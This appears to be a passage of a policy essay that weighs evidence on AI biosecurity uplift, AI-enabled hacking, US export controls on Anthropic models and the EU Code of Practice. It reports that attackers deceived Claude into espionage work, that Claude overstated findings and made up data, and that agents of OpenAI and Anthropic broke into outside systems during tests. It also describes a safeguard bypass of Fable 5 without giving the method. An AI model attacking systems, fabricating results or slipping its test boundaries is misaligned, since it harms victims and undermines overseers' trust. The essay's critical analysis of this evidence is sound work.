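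The abstract exaggerates the gain by saying that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, and the rise in accuracy from 5% to 17% is a factor of about 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without mentioning that it is an odds ratio. The abstract's claim about safeguards is a more serious exaggeration. It says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, but according to the main text, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never mentioned the subject.

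The study was also less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten participants answered questions both with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did a single task under one condition. Participants knew whether they had AI, and the researchers could not completely rule out that some in the comparison group secretly used it. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gain this large.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight tests, in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Scores were 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would otherwise have helped. This supports 1a3orn's point that a model's value depends on what other resources a person has. It is only one test, though, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

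### Companies' own trials

AI companies run uplift studies before releasing models and report them in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, AI gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Those safeguards burden the company, so the finding is more credible than a reassuring one from Anthropic would be. But some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, so few that the results could easily be misleading.

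A recent trial by an open-weight developer shows the problem in the other direction. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. There was no control group using only the internet. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total score.

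Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial cannot establish this because it had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helped. The 2023 classroom exercise had the same flaw. The sample was also too small. Even if a model enabled one novice in five to make some progress, a group of ten would include at most one such person 38% of the time.

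The trial was one of several reasons Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open models. That comparison suits a decision about one release, because withholding Beam would achieve little if equally capable models were already available. But it would be nearly circular as a regulatory standard, because each developer could point to models that others had already released, and the total risk could grow slightly with each release even if every model passed the test.

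Beam's scores on knowledge tests are less reassuring. It scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. In Zhang's study, mid-2025 models working alone averaged 41% on an earlier version of this test. The versions may differ in difficulty, but the scores suggest that open models have caught up with the closed ones that novices used in the 2025 trials.

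### Funding or design

| Study | Who paid for it or ran it | Compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise (2023) | Included staff of a foundation-funded group | Nothing | Questions to chatbots | Chatbots gave sensitive information |
| OpenAI's trial (2024) | A developer | Internet only | Written plans | No significant gain |
| Hong and colleagues | Industry body and philanthropic funders | Internet only | Laboratory work | No significant gain |
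| Zhang and colleagues | Staff of SecureBio and Scale AI | Internet only | Computer-based tasks | Accuracy more than tripled |
| Reflection AI | A developer | Another AI model | Written plans | Most people scored zero |

The studies' designs explain more of these differences than their funding does. The classroom exercise and Reflection's trial had sponsors with opposite interests, and their results supported opposite conclusions, but neither made the key comparison between AI and the internet. In the studies that did, the results depended heavily on the task. The age of the models probably matters too, since OpenAI tested GPT-4 and Zhang's participants used models released more than a year later.

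Funding could still have affected how the studies were designed. A foundation worried about pandemics has little reason to insist on a control group that might make the danger look smaller, and a developer about to release a model has little reason to pay for a large trial. Five studies are too few to separate these influences, especially since no two addressed the same question using the same models.

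The research community is also small, which makes its results less independent. SecureBio's staff worked on the classroom exercise, ran the Llama 2 experiment, co-wrote Zhang's study and helped design the laboratory trial that they later reanalysed. It also developed several of the tests that Zhang and Reflection used. A mistaken assumption at SecureBio about which skills matter could therefore affect most of this evidence, even though the papers have different authors and funders.

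### What the evidence could justify in 2023 and now

In 2023 the public evidence showed that chatbots would discuss dangerous biology with people who had no training, but not that they helped more than a search engine. This justified asking developers to run proper tests, but not imposing a ban or a threshold.

The US government reached a similar position. Weak evidence had helped to put open-weight models on the agenda, and in October 2023 an executive order required a report on their risks and benefits. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion saw this as a possible step towards a ban. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks rather than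 impose restrictions now.

The evidence now supports the claim that AI substantially helps novices with knowledge and planning, but it supports only a weaker claim about laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 did not greatly increase the share of novices who finished, although the results do not rule out a doubling. The trial did not test newer models or people with substantial laboratory experience. A regulator could reasonably use these results to justify requiring laboratory trials of new models, but they do not establish a level of capability above which an open release becomes unacceptable.

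Such trials are affordable for a large developer. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, one of the people who ran it wrote in an essay for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Four new leading models came out during the trial. He proposes running a trial about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial then found a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. He notes that this works only if the developer can reverse the release, which excludes open-weight models. For those, the laboratory results would have to come before release.

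## Anthropic's reports on AI hacking as grounds for regulation

Anthropic's unpublished tests were among the few pieces of direct evidence in the 2023 dispute over AI and biological weapons. The company has published far more about hacking. In November 2025 it reported that spies had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company would not sell it to the general public. Two months later the US government acted on the danger of hacking by restricting two successors to that model, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on one of them.

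### The espionage report of November 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack that ran at scale largely without human intervention.

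Anthropic did not name the victims or the software the attackers used. It also left out "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker on their own networks. It did not define the 80 to 90% figure, which it based on the pace and volume of requests to Claude. In the report's two worked examples, the human operators spent between 2 and 20 minutes while Claude worked for one to six hours, so humans accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time. Elsewhere Anthropic puts the human share of "total effort" at 10 to 20%. Without a definition or the logs, outsiders cannot reproduce either number.

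US senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that try to use regulation to their own advantage. The Stack quotes LeCun as accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

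LeCun had an interest too, since his employer had released models openly. His charge about motive had little support in the report, which proposed no rule and did not mention open-weight models. The attack was not clear evidence for restricting those models either, because the spies had misused a closed model despite its safeguards. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once people run it on their own machines.

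The complaint that the study was dubious was better supported. A security specialist who writes as djnn objected that almost nothing in the report could be verified and that it gave defenders no way to spot a similar attack. The Stack contrasts it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators of compromise and explained why it was highly confident that the group used a language model, while admitting that no single observation proved it.

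Anthropic may have had fewer distinctive traces to share, because the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, and victims of espionage seldom want publicity. The company says it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Some officials may have been able to check the account, but Murphy's colleagues in Congress and the public could not. Anthropic's record also gave them some reason to be cautious. In 2024 its security chief claimed that an earlier Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with very simple prompts. A researcher then showed that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in the security chief's example and the fix.

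Some of the report's claims deserve more trust than others. Anthropic admitted that attackers had deceived Claude into helping them, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. These admissions are more credible because they reflect badly on the product. The claims about Claude's speed and independence are also good advertising, and Anthropic went on to argue that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence and that security teams should start using AI. A reader can reasonably accept that the misuse happened and still doubt that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

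### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Five months later, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made the much larger claim that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's staff had used it to identify thousands of serious flaws, one of them 27 years old. It also turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

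More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its code and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. The company promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

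Like the advance registration of a drug trial, a hash stops a company from changing its claims afterwards. But Anthropic chose which flaws to hash, and the hashes cannot confirm the total number. For the total, the company relied on contractors it had hired, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the pattern held, the remaining flaws would include more than a thousand critical ones. But their procedure sent the most severe-looking flaws for human review first, so the 198 may not have been typical of the rest.

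### The UK government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, ran its own tests on Mythos Preview. It had been testing AI models for hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors on tasks that Anthropic had not designed.

The first tests in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* were separate puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

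The second set of tests simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, of a company's network, requires 32 steps to gain full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial control systems. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

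The successes prove that the capability existed, but ten attempts are too few to measure it precisely. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the apparent doubling between April and May could be chance. AISI also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

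AISI's results show that the model could carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks. AISI did not test the claim that made headlines, which was about how many unknown flaws the model had found in real software. Only the companies and volunteers who maintain that software could confirm those flaws, one at a time.

Anthropic's announcement changed policy in Washington before most of this checking was possible. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. By May 2026, the White House was considering a government review of powerful models before release, largely because of Mythos, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary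 version of this review.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, but had much stronger safeguards against hacking requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

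Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everybody off. In *A warning from Amazon*, Nolan (2026) called it the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as he confirmed in a post on X (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

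The official letters contain almost no evidence. In the first, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026) noted that he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown considered a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also says that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis in the public record. Most of that record came from Anthropic's own announcements and AISI's tests of the earlier model.

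The new technical evidence came from Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on 11 June about a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

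Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so its warning went against its own interest, although it also develops competing models. This makes its claim that the bypass worked more credible, but Anthropic never denied that. The two sides disagreed about whether the resulting output was dangerous.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it lists, including a small, cheap version of Claude, reproduced the demonstration. If Amazon published its report, anyone with access to those models could repeat this comparison.

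Katie Moussouris is the only outsider known to have read the report in June. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and that the model had done what defenders need it to do. Anthropic chose her and showed her the report, so her view deserves less weight than that of a reviewer picked by the government or by both sides. The administration instead called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, but her politics have no bearing on what the report contained.

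Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models but adds little to her account of what Amazon had found.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis for the supposed risk, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the people who had prepared them. In the same letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

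The evidence for lifting the controls is a little better, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the bypass in more than 99% of cases. It says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its tests weaken the case for the original order, but the phrase is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often.

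### Whether the warnings were against Anthropic's interest

A warning deserves extra weight if it harms the company that issues it. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, thinks Anthropic's warnings benefit the company, and has accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic presents its warnings as a public service, and says it published the espionage report to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences.

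At first sight, the events of 2026 suggest that Anthropic's warnings were sincere. The White House opposed its plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 120 organisations instead of 50, and the June order took its best product off the market for more than two weeks. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the damage outlasted the controls, because customers learned that an American model could become unavailable overnight and began to consider open-source alternatives. If Anthropic meant its warnings to burden makers of open models, the plan failed in this respect.

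But a loss is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the administration was openly hostile to AI regulation, and the June order followed a report by Amazon, not one by Anthropic. The company may have misjudged the reaction. Its decision in April not to put the model on general sale is better evidence, because it knew it was giving up customers.

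Anthropic still stood to gain from that sacrifice. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave early access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. It provided up to $100 million in free credits and set a price for use beyond them. A model that some of the world's largest companies need for their defence is an attractive product. By June Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors pay more for a company they believe is ahead of its competitors.

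Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks both of these readings can be true. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies also face cheaper rivals and have little to protect their position. He worries that governments will let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, likewise attributes the companies' calls for slower development to both safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

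Their view fits the record best, and it implies that regulators should weigh each claim separately. Anthropic's admission that spies had misused Claude hurt the company, so it deserves extra weight. Its account of Mythos's capabilities served its interests, and would have deserved little more weight than an ordinary product announcement if AISI had not tested the model. In June, the company instead had an interest in showing that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual, so readers should treat its comparison with other models as cautiously as a drug company's report that its product is safe.

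### The dispute over open-weight models

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that by July both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Both stand to gain from scrutiny of open models, although OpenAI has released one itself.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei bases his case on the fact that a developer cannot recall an open model or update its safeguards. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, since no single company can control who uses them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones.

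The danger that open models add depends on what they can do. In July Kahn described a security firm's claim that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, had equalled Mythos. He thought the firm had shown only that GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws, as several other public models could, and not that it could combine them into working attacks without human help. He expected some open model to do that within months. A regulator could test for this ability directly, because anyone can download open models.

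In Anthropic's June comparison, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon results. Anthropic cited this to show that Fable 5 had given nobody a new ability. Supporters of restrictions on open models could cite the same result to show that an ability the US government considered a threat was already available without effective safeguards. Opponents could agree that it was available but reply that defenders used it every day. Both sides would accept the test result but disagree about how much harm the ability does.

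US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has also argued, in the case of Chinese models, that training a model on an American model's output is theft of intellectual property. If it is, that might justify trade measures, but it is a separate matter from safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

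### From a capability to a rule

AISI's tests showed that an AI model could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network. In response, a government could require tests before release, limit the strongest models to trusted defenders, license them, restrict open weights, or leave the models unregulated and spend money on better security. AISI itself advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. To choose between its options, a government would also need to know how often attackers use these models, how well safeguards stop them and how much defenders lose when access ends. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had published much on any of these.

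The administration used Mythos as a threshold of sorts. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. The day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. But a single company's product is a poor threshold. No developer could tell from it which test to run or what score would subject its own model to controls, and it doesn't show how much harm a model at that level would do.

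The bypass also raised the question of how badly safeguards must fail before a government withdraws a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, and that recalling a model for one of them would halt nearly all new releases. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, but a regulator could check its premise by testing other companies' safeguards. The statement also supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent and grounded in technical facts.

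Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but the companies writing the scale are among those whose products it would judge. The first criterion also counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so as the industry's ordinary models become better at hacking, a bypass that exposes the same dangerous ability would receive a lower score. Reflection AI's comparison of its model with other open ones has the same defect.

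## The EU Code of Practice and the companies' own safety frameworks

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting has no legal force, but a similar document in the European Union, the Code of Practice, is more powerful. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a short list of duties, and the Code details how they can meet them. Much of the Code's safety chapter resembles policies that AI companies had already written for themselves, so their compliance with the law is now judged partly against their own practice.

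### What the Code is and who wrote it

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

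Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out ten more detailed commitments. Before releasing a model, companies must identify its risks, test it, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. Two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

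The Commission appointed nine chairs and vice-chairs to lead drafting of the safety chapter. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they call themselves independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The nine included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the institute behind the 2023 paper on open models. GovAI's foundation funding gives it an interest, though not a commercial one.

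Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. By the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

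The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure they all apply the Code consistently. This gives the regulated companies a say in how the Code is interpreted as well.

### Enforcement since August 2026

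The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

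By then the AI Office had a serious case to look into. In July OpenAI revealed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during the company's own tests. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports. But the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, so it had sent them more questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company's reports can therefore be incomplete even if it hides nothing.

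In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research activities, so the companies may argue that it does not cover incidents during internal tests. Nobody yet knows how strictly the AI Office will interpret the Code's vaguer terms.

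### Where the safety measures came from

AI companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks in 2023. In them, a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2024, several companies promised governments that they would write one. Adopting a framework is now the first commitment for every developer that signs the Code's safety chapter.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes these frameworks as an established best practice. It cites three works in support, one of them by the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum. The paper also says it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks.

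In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with what companies had already published. For each safety measure in the draft, they searched the frameworks, model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) and other papers of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures.

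The study presents its quotations as evidence of industry precedent, to inform talks between regulators and developers. It says that they do not indicate legal compliance and that it takes no position on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain. However, the Oxford initiative that published the study also employed Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, founded SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement of the Act. These ties matter little for the accuracy of the quotations, which anyone can check, but they matter more for the judgement that a quotation was relevant to a measure.

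The argument for this method is that the companies' own documents are good evidence of what is feasible, because a company has little reason to promise publicly something it considers unworkable. A developer cannot easily tell a regulator that a measure is impossible or ruinously expensive if five competitors have promised it in writing.

The documents are much weaker evidence that a measure works. They record what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Even if all five companies carry out the measure, it may fail for all of them. They may also have copied one another, in which case the quotations all come from one source. There are more than a dozen companies, so the five may be in the minority, and a match doesn't establish that a measure is standard practice.

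Repeating the study today would produce even weaker evidence, because companies now write their frameworks with the Code in mind. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the Code, but also on METR's summary of what companies' policies have in common and on a new Californian law. If many developers adopted such a template, a later study would find nearly all of them in agreement with the Code, but only because they had taken their text from it.

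### "State of the art" as a legal reference

Laws often refer to the state of the art so that legislators need not rewrite them whenever technology improves. How strict such a law is depends on whose knowledge counts. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels that a law can refer to: the rules that practitioners generally accept, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. Under the third and strictest, a reactor's operator had to take every precaution that was necessary according to current science. If engineers could not yet build a necessary precaution, the authorities had to refuse the licence.

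The Code's glossary defines similar levels. "Best practice" means the methods accepted among developers of systemic-risk models as the best at assessing and reducing risk, so a rule that relied on it alone would be circular. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It includes work by universities and public institutes, so a company cannot satisfy it only by showing that its competitors do the same.

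The Code requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods to test models and estimate risk, but their safeguards only have to be "appropriate". Under the glossary, a company can meet that requirement through best practice if the safeguard is suitable and necessary for its purpose. According to an introductory clause, companies will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that relies on a best practice must also keep a written justification for the AI Office. Even so, the Code ties risk measurement more firmly to outside research than it ties safeguards.

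Companies can influence the state of the art too, since they carry out much of the research on testing models before release. If a few companies keep the best methods to themselves, neither the AI Office nor smaller developers can tell what the state of the art is. Even the best existing test could also miss a dangerous capability. The reference to the state of the art therefore has to be combined with a separate rule that a company may proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

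### Acceptable risk, as the company defines it

The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, explains which safeguards each tier requires, and judges whether its own model passes. The Code contains no numerical limit on risk, so a company could in principle write criteria that its next model was certain to meet.

Several conditions make this harder. A company must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For these it must use measurable tiers, with at least one above the model's current level. It must also add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do.

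The Code requires a company to define a tier that its model has not yet reached, but this does not ensure that the tier is set at the right level. A company whose model reaches the top tier can add another above it. The company must record how and why it changed the framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the new version. The AI Office could then challenge the change, but the Code does not require the company to get the Office's approval.

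The timing rules are also looser than in drug research, where a company must name the main outcome before the trial begins. A developer must have its framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the Code describes 20 business days, or about four weeks, as a suitable period for most evaluations. A company writing its first framework could therefore finish it after the tests had begun, when it already knew some of the scores.

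The reporting rules make it harder for companies to present evidence selectively. A company's report to the AI Office must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. The company must also state the conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. These rules resemble the US drug regulator's demand for complete data, except that the company decides which tests are relevant.

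### Relief for models that resemble an earlier one

A company can skip some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For the risk in question, it then needs no outside evaluation before release and does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to update its report every six months. These exemptions are sensible because repeating every test on a slightly changed model would waste money and evaluators' time.

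The difficulty is that a reference model may count as safe on the company's own judgement. A model can qualify if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if no one had assessed it to the Code's standard. It can also qualify if the company has assessed it and judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. The AI Office need not have agreed with the report.

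The Code limits this in three main ways:

- The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company must know of no other difference that could make the new model materially riskier, and must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The company must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well enough. This generally prevents it from using a competitor's closed model.

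A reference model can also lose its status if the company has reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the duties it skipped.

These conditions make the relief much narrower than Reflection AI's comparison of its model with other open ones. Small differences could still add up, because the text does not clearly rule out using each new model as the reference for the next. If each of ten successive models scored one point higher than the one before, the last would be ten points above the original. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare every model with the most recent one that had a full outside evaluation.

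The Code also exempts a company from its rules on protecting a model from theft if some open-weight model is more capable. A thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one that anyone can download. But the exemption applies whether or not the open model is safe, so a reckless release by one developer would reduce other developers' security duties.

### Outside evaluators and the AI Office's own tests

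Before releasing a model, a company must normally have qualified outside evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own staff. The Code defines these evaluators as people or organisations that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. The company must give them adequate access, time and computing power, and include any available reports from them in its own report to the AI Office. The evaluators keep control over publication, although confidentiality agreements may restrict what the company can pass on.

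A company may go without outside evaluators if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A failed search does not require the company to delay the release, so the only people who have tested the model may be its own employees.

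After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The AI Office is still working out who counts as independent. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is hard to define because companies often pay for the tests.

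The strongest check is the AI Office's power to evaluate a model without relying on the company's choice of evaluator. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can do this itself or appoint outside experts if the company's information is insufficient. It can then order changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. But developers do not need approval before release, so the model may already be in use when the AI Office finds a problem.

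### Who sits on the scientific panel

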